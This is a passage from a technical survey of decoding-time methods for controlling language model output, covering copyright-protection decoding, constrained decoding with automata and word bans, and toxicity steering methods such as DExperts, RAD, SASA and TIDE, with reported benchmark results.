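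They tested the method on excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels, using six measures of exact and near-exact copying. For each measure, they calculated how much of the gap between the risky and safe models a method closed, and they counted an average of 75% as high protection. In one test, they paired Llama 3.1 70B with TinyComma 1.8B, a small safe model they had trained. At high protection, Anchored Decoding scored 4.02 out of 5 for fluency, and 53% of the factual claims in its biographies were correct. MemFree scored 3.18 and 37%, and TinyComma alone scored about 3.0 and 9%. Instructing the risky model not to output copyrighted text did not achieve high protection in any of the six model pairs tested.

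Anchored Decoding made generation about 1.1 times slower than Llama alone and required about 2.6% more computation. It also needs both models' probabilities at every step, so customers who receive only text cannot use it. MemFree had no measurable slowdown, but it reached high protection in only one of the six pairs. The comparison does not show how MemFree would perform with a full index, because He and colleagues gave the filter only the most relevant passage for each prompt.

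The formal guarantee limits copying only if the budget is small enough. Suppose the safe model gives each token of a passage a probability of 5%. Copying the passage with certainty requires a divergence of about 3 per token, the natural logarithm of 20, so a budget of 3 per token permits it. With a budget of 1, the chance of copying 50 such tokens from the start is at most about a third. He and colleagues tried budgets from 0.1 to 20, so at the higher settings the evidence against copying comes from their tests, not the theorem. They also offer a stricter version, which limits how much more likely any single text can become than under the safe model. At the same level of protection, it produced text that was more fluent but less factually accurate.

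The guarantee is also relative to the safe model, so Anchored Decoding can reproduce copyrighted text that ended up in that model's training data. He and colleagues add that staying within the budget does not prove that an output is legal.

### Why a copy filter misses new abuse

A developer with access to the training data can list everything that a copying filter must block, yet near-copies still get through. Nobody can make such a list for toxicity, because it would have to include insults that no one has written yet. MemFree would also miss much of the abuse that is copied, because it checks for runs of ten tokens and many insults are shorter. It could stop a model from reciting a long, widely reposted racist text word for word, but it would also stop the model from quoting that text in a history lesson.

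Anchored Decoding does not need a list of text to block, and He and colleagues suggest that other safe models could enforce other policies. Their current safe model would protect poorly against abuse, because developers chose its training data by licence, and old public-domain books can be openly racist. To reduce toxicity, the safe model would have to be one that rarely produces abuse. The method would then make both copied and new insults less likely, but not impossible.

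## Banning words and restricting output to a fixed form

MemFree, the copy filter, sets a token's probability to zero whenever the token would complete a ten-token run that appears in the index. The same operation can enforce any rule that a program can check as the model writes, such as a ban on certain words or a requirement that the answer be a number. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) uses it to make models write valid requests to web services. Koo, Liu and He (2024) note in *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* that tuning makes a model follow such rules more often but cannot guarantee that it will. A hard constraint can guarantee this, but only for what the rule states.

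### The mask

At every step of generation, the program does three things:

1. It works out which tokens the rule allows next. This list of allowed and forbidden tokens is the mask.
2. It sets the score of every forbidden token to minus infinity. Since e raised to minus infinity is zero, those tokens get a probability of zero.
3. Decoding picks one of the remaining tokens, and the program updates its record of how far the text has got.

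As with MemFree, the remaining tokens share the removed probability in proportion to their own. If p is the model's original probability, the new probability of an allowed token t is:

p′(t) = p(t) / (sum of p over all allowed tokens)

The effect is largest when the rule forbids the likely tokens. If the allowed tokens had a combined probability of 0.01, each would become 100 times as likely, and the text would continue with something the model almost never writes.

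### From a rule to a list of tokens

To fill in the mask, the program needs a quick way to tell what may come next. The usual tool is a finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of states. Each character of the text moves it from one state to another, and the text obeys the rule if the machine finishes in an accepting state. Suppose the answer must be a whole number from 1 to 10. The automaton then needs three states:

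| Text so far | What may follow |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Any digit from 1 to 9 |
| 1 | 0, or the end of the answer |
| 2 to 9, or 10 | Only the end of the answer |

Tokens complicate this because one token can hold several characters. If the vocabulary has "10" as a single token, that token must lead straight from the first state to the last. Koo and colleagues build a second machine from the model's vocabulary to convert tokens into characters, then use a standard operation to merge the two machines into one that reads tokens directly. The developer builds the vocabulary machine once for each model and can then combine it with any rule. This system prepared constraints about 7,000 times faster than an earlier system that handled tokens with special-purpose code.

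A finite automaton cannot check that every opening bracket has a closing one, because brackets can be nested to any depth and the automaton has a fixed number of states. For such rules, developers write a grammar and use an automaton with a stack, which records the brackets that are still open. The automaton adds an entry for each opening bracket, removes one for each closing bracket, and lets the text end only when the stack is empty. This is enough for common data formats and for the syntax of most programming languages.

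### Soundness and completeness

A constrained decoder is sound if every output it produces obeys the rule. It is complete if it can produce every output the rule permits. Either property is easy to achieve alone. A program that always answers "OK" is sound for almost any rule about politeness, and a model with no mask is complete.

A checker must look ahead to block all invalid text without also blocking valid text. Nagy, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *ChopChop*, give the example of a model that must write a sum of odd numbers with an even total. If it has written "1+2", it can still produce a valid answer, such as "1+221", so a checker should not reject the text for containing an even number. Their software checks whether any ending would make the text valid. It forbids "+" as the next token, since that would leave 2 as one of the numbers, but allows another "2". They point out that no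 general algorithm can do this, even for some rules that are easy to check on finished text. Users therefore supply functions that approximate the set of valid endings.

An incomplete constraint, which rejects some valid output, can make a model perform much worse. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, tested a published constraint meant to block programs with type errors, such as adding a number to a list. It supports most of TypeScript but rejects some valid code, including calls to functions that appear later in the file. They gave six models standard programming problems and ran each program against a set of tests. In all but two settings, the models solved significantly more problems without the constraint. Qwen 2.5 32B, at the least random setting, solved 82.3% of one problem set without it and 72.3% with it.

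The cause was mostly unfinished programs. When the constraint rejected valid code that the model was about to write, the model continued with unlikely text and often ran until it hit the time or length limit. In another experiment, the researchers varied how complete a syntax constraint was. A complete constraint improved results by 2.5% for a 32-billion-weight model and by up to 54% for a 2-billion-weight model, while incomplete ones cut them by up to 97%. The equivalent loss in a chatbot is harder to measure because prose has no tests to pass, but a word ban that also blocks harmless words is incomplete in the same sense.

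### Why a phrase is harder to ban than a token

A model can usually still write "stupid" when the token for that word is banned, because most vocabularies also contain shorter pieces and single letters. It could write "st" and "upid", or spell the word out. A six-letter word has five gaps between letters where it could be split, so there are 2⁵ = 32 ways to divide it into tokens if the vocabulary contains all the pieces. Capital letters and a leading space create further versions.

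Banning a word's pieces as well as the word itself blocks harmless words that share those pieces. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, met this problem when they had language models play Taboo, a party game in which a player describes a word without using certain related words. One of their methods banned every token that begins with the stem of a forbidden word, and every token that the stem itself begins with. On one Italian card, the forbidden phrase was "per la miseria", an exclamation that contains the everyday words "per" (for) and "la" (the). For that card, the method banned 2,171 tokens, including the one for "larghezza" (width). It banned an average of 469 tokens per card, from a vocabulary of about 262,000.

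An automaton that reads characters recognizes "stupid" however the tokenizer splits it. The developer can write a rule that forbids the whole word but permits "stupidly". After "stupid", the mask removes spaces, punctuation and the end of the text, leaving only tokens that continue the word. This rule is sound and complete, but a model that has written "stupid" as a plain insult can then only turn it into "stupidly" or a nonsense word.

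Banning phrases brings the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation* (Jon, Varis and colleagues, 2023), a study of English-to-Czech translation, describes a filter that blocks only the last piece of a forbidden expression. If the expression were "shut up", the filter would block "up" after "shut", but the model could still write "shut your mouth".

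Some programs therefore go back and replace text they have already generated. Candussio and colleagues' other method lets the model generate freely and checks each word once it is complete. If the word's stem matches a forbidden one, the program returns to the word's first token, forbids that token at that position and continues from there. *Per* and *la* remain available everywhere else. *Antislop* (2025) extends this approach to patterns of phrasing, such as the overused "not x, but y". Its software scans the text for the pattern, returns to the start of the earliest match and picks a different token from the saved alternatives. In its test on a small Qwen model, this eliminated the pattern. The method delays a chatbot's output because the program must hold text back until it has ruled out a match.

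### Masking compared with choosing among clean sentences

A deployer who bans a word probably wants the text the model would have written if it had happened not to use that word. Masking the word one step at a time does not give this result. Suppose a model begins a sentence with opening A or opening B, each with a probability of 0.5. Opening A is hostile, and only 10% of its endings avoid the banned word, compared with 90% for opening B, which is friendly.

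If the model wrote many sentences freely and someone discarded the unclean ones, 0.5 × 0.1 = 5% of the original sentences would be clean ones that start with A, and 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% would be clean ones that start with B. A would therefore open 10% of the clean sentences. With a mask, the model still chooses A half the time, because neither opening breaks the rule. The mask then removes the likely endings and forces the sentence into one of the rare clean ones. This makes opening A five times as common as it is among the filtered sentences. A mask that bans insults therefore produces too many sentences that were likely to end in an insult and were forced to end another way.

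The general formula shows where the two procedures part. Let C(t) be the probability that the model's own continuation, after token t, would obey the rule to the end. The probability of t among sentences that obey the rule is:

p(t) × C(t) / (sum of p(u) × C(u) over all tokens u)

A sound and complete mask replaces C(t) with 1 if any permitted ending exists, however unlikely, and with 0 if none does.

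Grammar-aligned decoding estimates C(t) from the model's own samples. It starts with the mask's values and corrects them as the samples show how much probability the rule removes later in the text. If the first sample starts with A, the program calculates that 90% of the endings are forbidden and lowers C(A) from 1 to 0.1. The next sample then starts with A about 9% of the time (0.05 / 0.55). Once a sample starts with B, the program lowers C(B) to 0.9, and A's share settles at the correct 10%. Real text has far more than two possible openings, so the estimates improve slowly and early samples remain distorted.

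Discarding whole sentences that break the rule gives exactly the right proportions, but it takes two attempts on average in the example and 1,000 if only one sentence in 1,000 obeys, so researchers are looking for faster methods. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* uses a standard technique called Markov chain Monte Carlo. It repeatedly proposes a change to the current sample and decides at random whether to accept it, with odds that depend on how probable the two versions are. Every sample obeys the rule, and the proportions approach the correct ones as the process runs. Sun and Meel (2026), in *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*, still describe existing techniques for a common class of automata as either distorting the probabilities or sacrificing efficiency. Their method relies on a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model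 of text for which such calculations are feasible.

The distortion is worst when the permitted continuations are improbable. Reddy, Walker and colleagues find in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* that masking can then produce answers that have the right form at every step but the wrong meaning. They propose generating a draft first, then a constrained answer based on it. Sampling in the correct proportions would reduce abuse in one way, by making the model choose hostile openings less often. It would not remove abuse that the rule fails to recognise, because the rule counts those sentences as clean.

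### The same meaning in other words

The Taboo study measured how much of a forbidden meaning models still convey when certain words are banned. Candussio and colleagues copied 194 cards from an Italian edition of the game. Each card has a target word and a list of forbidden words, and the models had to describe the target in at most 30 words. The researchers tested Google's Gemma 3 4B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and ran gpt-oss-20b both with and without written reasoning before the answer. A description counted as valid if it didn't contain the target word, a forbidden word or a word with the same root as a forbidden word.

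| Model | No rule | Instruction only | Mask set in advance | Check and rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.0% | 91.2% | 98.5% | 96.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b without reasoning | 24.7% | 72.2% | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b with reasoning | 34.0% | 97.4% | 92.3% | 87.1% |

With no rule, about half of the descriptions used a forbidden word exactly as listed. The mask set in advance reduced this to zero for every model, and checking and rewriting reduced it to between 0% and 1%. Most of the remaining failures under both methods came from a word that the software did not ban. When gpt-oss-20b used the mask and did not reason first, it gave away the target word in 17.5% of its descriptions, compared with 3.1% under the instruction alone. Its rate with no rule was 12.9%, so the mask explains only part of the 17.5% rate.

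The descriptions still conveyed the target. The researchers asked Gemma to guess each word and counted a success if the word's first token was among its ten most probable guesses. It succeeded on 24.7% of its own descriptions written without a rule, 17.5% of those written under the mask and 11.3% of those written under the instruction. Eight people who guessed from a sample of the different systems' descriptions found the target in 38% of cases when software had constrained the words and in 23% when the model had only been instructed. Candussio and colleagues suggest that a hard ban pushes a model towards less obvious but more exact paraphrases, whereas an instructed model becomes vague.

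The human test had only 160 guesses, divided among several conditions, so the gap between 38% and 23% is uncertain. The study also contains no toxic text, and its models were trying to convey the target because the game requires it. It shows that a model can express a meaning without the listed words, but it doesn't measure how often a chatbot would do so after a ban on slurs. Jon and colleagues found a simpler form of evasion in translation, where models used a forbidden word with a different grammatical ending. A list of roots can catch that, but it can't catch contempt expressed in entirely different words. This fits with Gehman and colleagues' finding that a word filter made GPT-2 only slightly less toxic.

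About 6% of the descriptions written under a constraint slipped from Italian into another language, while none of those written under an instruction did. A list of banned words in one language would miss a translated insult. The researchers also tried moving Gemma's internal calculations away from the forbidden concepts, without masking any tokens. Only 55.7% of the resulting descriptions were valid, and nearly 45% of those in the human test changed language.

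### Telling a model not to say a word

Telling a model not to use a word is easier than masking the word, and customers can do it even if they can send and receive only text. The failures of such instructions follow a pattern. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small tuned model, on 2,500 prompts with one obvious answer, such as "Spill the ___" (beans). He measured the probability that the model would give that answer, then told it not to use the word and sampled 16 answers to each prompt, 40,000 in all.

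When the original probability of the word was below 0.2, the model used it anyway in 5% of answers. When the probability was 0.8 or more, it did so in 44%. If P is the original probability, the curve that best fits the results is:

violation rate = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 × P))

At P = 0.5, this gives about 17%. The curve describes averages, and individual prompts varied widely. So an instruction is least reliable when the forbidden word is most likely, as an insult might be after several hostile messages.

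Naming the forbidden word in the instruction can also raise its probability. This happened in 27% of the prompts on which the model failed, but also in 13% of those on which it succeeded. Rana concludes that in most failures the instruction did not lower the probability enough. For words that were already likely before the instruction, he suggests checking the text after the model has written it.

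This was a severe test, because the forbidden word was the correct answer and the model had to reply with exactly one word. In the Taboo study, where models had 30 words to work with, 2.6% of Gemma's descriptions and 16% of those by gpt-oss-20b without reasoning contained a forbidden word when the models were only instructed to avoid it. With reasoning, gpt-oss-20b's rate was 1%, and it produced more valid descriptions under the instruction than under either constraint. A model that reasons can plan a sentence that avoids the forbidden word, whereas a mask acts only when the word is about to appear. For a capable model, a mask may therefore add little to average performance, but it does prevent the listed words from ever appearing, however likely the context makes them.

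### Approved lists and checkable properties

The guarantee is most valuable when someone can write down every acceptable answer. Suppose a bank's assistant may send only the 40 replies its staff have reviewed. An automaton that accepts only those texts gives every other text a probability of zero. The model cannot insult a customer, invent an interest rate or repeat a stranger's address unless one of the 40 replies does so. This holds whatever the model's weights or the customer's message, as long as the program enforcing the constraint works correctly. Because the list is short, the software can also avoid the distortion caused by step-by-step masking. It can calculate the model's probability for each complete reply, divide by the total for all 40 and choose a reply according to the resulting probabilities.

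Less restrictive versions keep some of this strength. Koo and colleagues' system can limit an answer to passages taken word for word from a reference text, which prevents the model from making up a quotation. *Constrained Decoding for Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference* describes a mask that compares the most recent text with the patterns of email addresses, US social security numbers, IP addresses and credit card numbers, and blocks tokens before any of these is complete. This matters when a product shows words as the model generates them, because a filter that runs afterwards may act only after the user has read the number. The mask can't protect a diagnosis or a family secret in this way, because neither has a fixed format.

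When a model writes computer code, constraints can govern what the code does as well as its form. *AGDECODE* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) constrains models that write C programs so that the code cannot divide by zero, use a variable before it has a value or follow a pointer that leads nowhere. If a model tries to divide 16 by a number that the user will supply, the software blocks the division unless the program has established that the number is not zero. In another example, the researchers removed a line that checked whether a list existed, and the software then blocked the model from writing code that read from the list.

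To decide such cases, the software translates the unfinished program into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver. The solver sometimes fails to reach an answer. In the cautious setting, the software then rejects the token, which keeps the decoder sound but makes it incomplete. In the other setting, it accepts the token and checks again later, so the unfinished program has no guarantee until then. Maghera and colleagues prove that the method is sound and complete if the solver is. Their guarantee covers the three named faults, so a program without them can still do the wrong thing.

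The same technique can also enforce harmful forms. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) warns that the technique could help someone produce malicious database queries that are guaranteed to be valid.

Open conversation has no list of approved responses, partly because there are so many possible responses. A vocabulary of 262,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁰⁸ sequences of 20 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still too many for anyone to review. Users also ask about things that no reviewer foresaw. A deployer can list forbidden words instead, but such a list blocks some legitimate speech, such as a victim's account of abuse, and misses insults that use other words.

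Even a complete list of harmless sentences would not be enough to prevent hateful replies, because the meaning of a sentence depends on the conversation. "Yes, I completely agree" is a polite reply to a remark about the weather, but it is an endorsement if the user has just called for the expulsion of an ethnic minority. An automaton that processes only the model's answer cannot distinguish the two cases. The constraint must also depend on what the user wrote and what the answer means in response to it.

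## Steering word choice away from toxic text

Steering estimates how likely the text is to turn out toxic, whereas a word ban applies a fixed rule. Before each token, the software bases this estimate on everything written so far and lowers the probability of the riskier tokens.

### Weighting tokens by what may follow

The formula for choosing among sentences that obey a word ban also applies to toxicity. It is an instance of Bayes' rule, which updates a probability given new information. Among clean texts, the probability of the next token t is proportional to p(t) × C(t), where p(t) is the model's own probability and C(t) is now the probability that the finished text will be clean if t comes next. Software can check directly for a banned word but not for toxicity, so it has to estimate C(t) from examples that people have labelled.

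In the invented sentence "My new neighbour is so", the model gave "stupid" a probability of 0.04. Suppose that 30% of the texts that continue with "stupid" are clean, such as those that call the neighbour "stupidly generous", and that every other token leads to clean text. The new probability of "stupid" is 0.04 × 0.3 / (0.04 × 0.3 + 0.96), or about 0.012. This makes the token roughly a third as likely, but the model can still write the compliment.

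If C(t) were exact at every step, the model would produce no toxic text, because C(t) is zero for any token that completes an insult. Any remaining toxic text comes from errors in estimating C(t), and the methods differ mainly in how they estimate it.

### Four early methods

*Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) used this formula to control a finished model without retraining it for each purpose. Its method, PPLM, attaches a small toxicity classifier to the model's internal calculations. At each step, PPLM finds the small change to those calculations that would most improve the classifier's score and applies it, repeating this several times before the model computes its probabilities. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) found in *DExperts* that PPLM took 25 seconds to write up to 20 tokens, compared with 0.09 seconds for GPT-2 Large alone, and barely reduced toxicity.

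*GeDi* (2020) uses a second, smaller language model trained to write toxic or clean text depending on a label. This model computes the probability of each possible next token under both labels, and Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the text is clean. Models trained only to write text tend to be poor classifiers, so GeDi also trains the model to tell the two kinds of text apart.

The classifier in *FUDGE* (2021) comes closest to estimating C(t) directly. It learns from unfinished texts to predict whether the finished text will have the desired property. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023), or RAD, uses a small version of GPT-2 to rate the most probable next tokens. In training, this model learns to give every opening of a text the rating of the whole text. It reads from left to right, so it can reuse its earlier work and process only the new token at each step. If r(t) is the rating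 of the text with t added, between 0 and 1, the new probabilities are:

p′(t) ∝ p(t) × e^(β × r(t))

The deployer chooses the strength, β. If one token's rating is 0.1 higher than another's, steering multiplies its probability relative to the other's by 2.7 at β = 10 and by about 150 at β = 50.

Most of these methods give the toxicity estimate more weight than Bayes' rule would. Liu and colleagues, for example, ran GeDi with its recommended settings, which raise the estimated probability that text is clean to the 30th power. The extra weight compensates for weak estimates, but the result is no longer what the model would have written if it had stayed clean. It favours text rated especially safe, which may be less natural or less relevant.

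### DExperts

Liu and colleagues combined three language models. The base model writes the text. The "expert" is a model tuned on non-toxic comments, and the "anti-expert" is a model tuned on toxic ones. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities from the expert and the anti-expert, the new probabilities are:

p′(t) ∝ p(t) × (p⁺(t) / p⁻(t))^α

A token becomes more likely if the expert gives it a higher probability than the anti-expert does, and α sets the strength of the effect. The table shows an invented example with only two possible tokens and α = 1.5.

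| | Toxic token | Neutral token |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Expert | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Anti-expert | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (Expert / anti-expert)^1.5 | 0.032 | 2.62 |
| Base × the row above | 0.0063 | 2.10 |
| New probability | 0.003 | 0.997 |

The toxic token's probability falls from 20% to about 0.3%. If the model reached this point a million times, it would still pick the toxic token about 3,000 times.

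Under Bayes' rule, the ratio is the factor by which the token changes the odds that the text comes from the clean comments rather than the toxic ones. If those odds were even before the toxic token in the table, they would be 1 to 10 after it. With the corresponding probabilities of clean text as C(t), the original formula would reduce the toxic token only to about 3.4%, so DExperts is much stricter here.

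The comparison can pick up signals that a word list cannot. In Liu and colleagues' example, after the text "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", the anti-expert gives more weight to "her" than to "his" as the next word. Neither word is offensive, but "her" is more likely to lead to a description of violence.

Before combining the models, the software keeps only the base model's most likely tokens, using the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least 90%. This prevents the expert from introducing words that make no sense in the context. But if all the remaining tokens lead to an insult, as they might after the opening of a familiar vulgar phrase, steering cannot avoid one.

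Liu and colleagues trained the two smaller models on about 1.4 million non-toxic and 160,000 toxic comments rated by people. They then tested DExperts on GPT-2 Large with 10,000 of the non-toxic prompts from 2020. They measured fluency by perplexity, which indicates how hard the text is for a larger model to predict. A perplexity of 25 is like choosing among 25 equally likely tokens at each step, and lower values usually mean more natural text.

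| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Seconds per continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large alone | 0.53 | 0.52 | 25 | 0.09 |
| GeDi | 0.36 | 0.22 | 60 | 0.28 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.35 | 0.19 | 52 | 0.25 |
| DExperts, small expert and anti-expert | 0.30 | 0.12 | 38 | 0.19 |
| DExperts, large expert and anti-expert | 0.31 | 0.13 | 32 | 0.33 |

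Larger experts made the text more fluent but no less toxic. When the non-toxic expert generated text by itself, the toxicity probability was 0.46, close to that of untreated GPT-2. Tuning a model on clean comments evidently did little on its own, and most of the improvement came from the contrast with the toxic model.

People who compared pairs of continuations rated DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10% more often than they rated GPT-2 less toxic. They rated the two equally fluent. The toxicity gap is smaller than readers might expect from the table because the raters compared single continuations, not the worst of 25.

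With only about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of tuning on one graphics processor, DExperts reduced toxicity about as much as GeDi. A deployer could therefore build an anti-expert for a narrow problem, such as the insults common on one gaming forum. DExperts also cut the toxicity probability of GPT-3 Ada, the smallest GPT-3 model, from 0.52 to 0.11, even though OpenAI's interface then showed only the 100 most probable tokens at each step.

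### A replication in 2026

In May 2026, *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* repeated the experiment on GPT-2 Small, with one continuation per prompt. DExperts at α = 1.5 reduced the share of toxic continuations from 4.2% without steering to 0%, but increased the average time per continuation from 0.2 to 2.0 seconds.

The result of zero probably overstates how well the method works. The researchers describe their sample only as a subset of the 2020 prompts. Zero failures would be compatible with a true rate of 1% if the sample had 300 continuations, or 0.1% if it had 3,000. The original study's toxicity probability of 0.12 over 25 continuations means that at least 0.5% of the continuations were toxic, even at the stronger setting of α = 2. The replication also added a penalty for repeated words to the steered runs, which may have changed the results in other ways.

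The tenfold slowdown may not be typical either. DExperts runs three models instead of one, and Liu and colleagues found that it took two to three times as long as the base model. The larger slowdown in the replication probably came from how the researchers ran the models.

They also tested DExperts on prompts from ToxiGen, the test set of implicit hate, and 98.5% of continuations scored as safe. They attribute the drop from 100% to a weakness in the method, since the anti-expert was trained mostly on openly abusive comments. That explanation is plausible, but they did not run GPT-2 on these prompts without steering. Unsteered, it might have produced toxic text 2% of the time or 20%, so the experiment cannot show how much DExperts helped or whether it helped less than before. The score may also be too high, because Perspective API, which graded the text, can miss polite contempt.

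The steered ToxiGen runs took 3.2 seconds on average, and the researchers suggest that difficult prompts slow the method down. A simpler explanation is that they allowed 30 tokens in this test instead of 20. DExperts performs the same calculations for every token, whatever the prompt.

The replication used GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with about 117 million weights. It gives no evidence about how DExperts would affect a current assistant, which rarely produces openly abusive text and has to answer questions as well as continue sentences.

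### Reading the model's own representations

Newer methods look for signs of toxicity in calculations that the language model already performs, which avoids the added computation of running extra models. At each step, the model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, and computes the token scores from that. *Large Language Models Can Become Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called SASA that feeds these numbers to a simple classifier.

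They first ran about two million human-rated comments through the model and recorded its representation of each. From these, they calculated the flat boundary that best separates the toxic comments from the others. During generation, the software adds each likely token to the text in turn and measures how far the new representation lies from the boundary, and on which side. It rescales these distances into positive numbers m(t) that sum to 1, with higher values on the clean side. The new probabilities are:

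p′(t) ∝ p(t) × e^(β × m(t))

SASA has the same form as RAD, but doesn't use a separate reward model. In one example, after a hostile message ending "I wish you", SASA lowered the probability of "die" as the next word from 0.03 to 0.003.

Ko and colleagues prove that this formula is the best solution to a particular trade-off. It maximises:

(sum of p′(t) × m(t) over all tokens) − (1/β) × D(p′ ‖ p)

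D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Anchored Decoding also uses to measure change. The first term rewards tokens on the clean side of the boundary, and the second penalises moving away from the model's own probabilities. The proof takes m(t) as given, so it does not show that the boundary correctly separates toxic text from clean text. It also covers only one token at a time, and choosing the best token at each step may not produce the best finished text. The boundary is the best possible one only if the representations of toxic and clean comments follow bell-shaped distributions with the same spread, which Ko and colleagues assume to simplify the calculation.

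The table compares SASA with RAD at the strongest setting tested, β = 500. The "challenging" prompts are a subset of the 2020 prompts that reliably led models to produce toxic text.

| Model and prompts | Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, non-toxic | None | 0.33 | 0.19 | 6.6 |
| | RAD | 0.11 | 0.01 | 10.1 |
| | SASA | 0.08 | 0.01 | 12.1 |
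| Llama 2 7B, challenging | None | 0.87 | 0.97 | 5.3 |
| | RAD | 0.48 | 0.50 | 7.3 |
| | SASA | 0.43 | 0.45 | 7.2 |

On challenging prompts, SASA produced less toxic text at about the same perplexity. It also reduced toxicity on non-toxic prompts, but the text was less fluent. When Ko and colleagues weakened SASA until GPT-2's perplexity was about 10, SASA's expected maximum toxicity was 0.19, worse than RAD's 0.11. Even with SASA at full strength, nearly half of the challenging prompts led to at least one toxic continuation in 25.

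SASA worked better on a tuned model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whose toxicity probability on the challenging prompts fell from 0.89 to 0.17. Ko and colleagues suggest that tuning makes a model's representations more informative about risk. SASA increased Llama 2's running time only from 2.9 to 3.1 hours, while RAD took 5.6 hours. These times are only a rough comparison because the software was not optimised.

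Ko and colleagues also report far lower figures for untreated GPT-2 Large than the DExperts study, where the same model had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.53 and a perplexity of 25. Perspective API changes over time, which can explain the lower toxicity but not the lower perplexity. They nevertheless list DExperts with its old perplexity of 32 beside their own figure of 6.6 for the untreated model, which makes DExperts look much less fluent than it was.

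They also combined SASA with a ban on 403 words. On the challenging prompts, this reduced Llama 2's expected maximum toxicity from 0.43 to 0.18, but raised its perplexity from 7.2 to 19.7. The ban evidently removed abuse that SASA had let through, but made the text much less fluent.

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DSCD*, compare different stages of the same calculation. A model processes text through a stack of layers, and software can compute next-token probabilities from any layer, not just the last one. Dong and colleagues first find the layer whose representations of a safe and an unsafe text differ most, and call it the toxic layer. For each new token, they then choose a "safety layer", whose probabilities differ most from the toxic layer's, and a "hallucination layer", whose probabilities differ most from the last layer's. If q_T, q_S, q_H and q_L are the probabilities from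 the toxic, safety, hallucination and last layers, the score for token t is:

log( q_L(t) / (q_H(t) − q_S(t) + q_T(t)) )

The software applies this only to tokens to which the last layer already gives a fairly high probability, and rules out the rest. A faster version always uses the same toxic layer for a given model, such as layer 28 of 32 in Llama 2 7B Chat.

The names of the layers are interpretations, since the software picks the safety layer only because it differs from the toxic one. Some evidence supports the names. Dong and colleagues report that DSCD reduced the average probability of toxic tokens by 48.7%, while another combination of the same layers increased it by 11.2%.

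They tested the slower version on SafeEdit, a set of prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, and used a classifier to judge the answers. The average share of safe answers rose from 58% to 66% for Llama 2 7B Chat, from 43% to 51% for Mistral 7B and from 42% to 58% for Qwen2 7B. The fluency score fell for all three models, although the paper's abstract claims state-of-the-art fluency. Fluency hardly changed on several easier tests, but the untreated Llama model already gave few or no harmful answers on them. An earlier method, DINM, which edits the model's weights, raised Llama's share of safe answers to 95% but reduced fluency further.

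### Changing the representations or the input

SASA and DSCD read a model's internal representations but intervene only in the token probabilities. Activation steering changes the representations themselves while the model runs, without changing its weights or the decoding procedure. Researchers usually find a "toxic direction" by comparing the model's representations when it produces toxic and harmless text. If v is the difference between the two averages and h is the current representation, the simplest version replaces h with:

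h′ = h − c × v

The constant c sets the strength of the steering. PPLM was an early, similar method, but it calculated a new direction at every step. The Taboo study also used this approach when it tried to move Gemma's calculations away from forbidden concepts.

Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, leave decoding alone and change the input. A language model first converts each token of the prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding. Their method, TIDE, makes small random changes to these embeddings, lets the model write a continuation for each version, and scores the continuations with Perspective API. The scores indicate which direction of change reduces toxicity:

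direction = average of [(score after change − score before) / μ] × U

U is the random change and μ is its size. The software moves the embeddings a step against this direction and repeats this until the continuation scores below 0.5 or ten rounds have passed. The changes are so small that the embeddings still correspond to the original words, so the prompt's text stays the same.

Saglam and Kalogerias tested GPT-2 Large, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. They rescored all the earlier methods they compared, so changes to Perspective don't skew the comparison. The table gives their results for GPT-2 Large on the challenging prompts, with three continuations per prompt. DeStein is a form of activation steering.

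| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 63.9% | 4.1 |
| SASA, β = 100 | 0.58 | 62.1% | 4.2 |
| DExperts | 0.53 | 56.2% | 4.2 |
| RAD, β = 100 | 0.13 | 4.6% | 7.2 |
| DeStein | 0.12 | 6.2% | 8.7 |
| TIDE | 0.16 | 0.3% | 5.5 |

SASA and DExperts barely worked in this test because the researchers used a low temperature. Temperature controls how random the output is, and the software divides the token scores by it before computing probabilities. At a temperature of 0.1, each probability is in effect raised to the tenth power and then rescaled. If a toxic token has a probability of 0.8 and a clean one 0.2, the odds of the toxic token rise from 4:1 to about 1,000,000:1. Even if steering then makes the toxic token ten times less likely, the model still almost always picks it. At a temperature of 1, SASA halved GPT-2's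 expected maximum toxicity on the same prompts, from 0.91 to 0.45. A deployer who relies on steering therefore needs to test it at the temperature the product uses.

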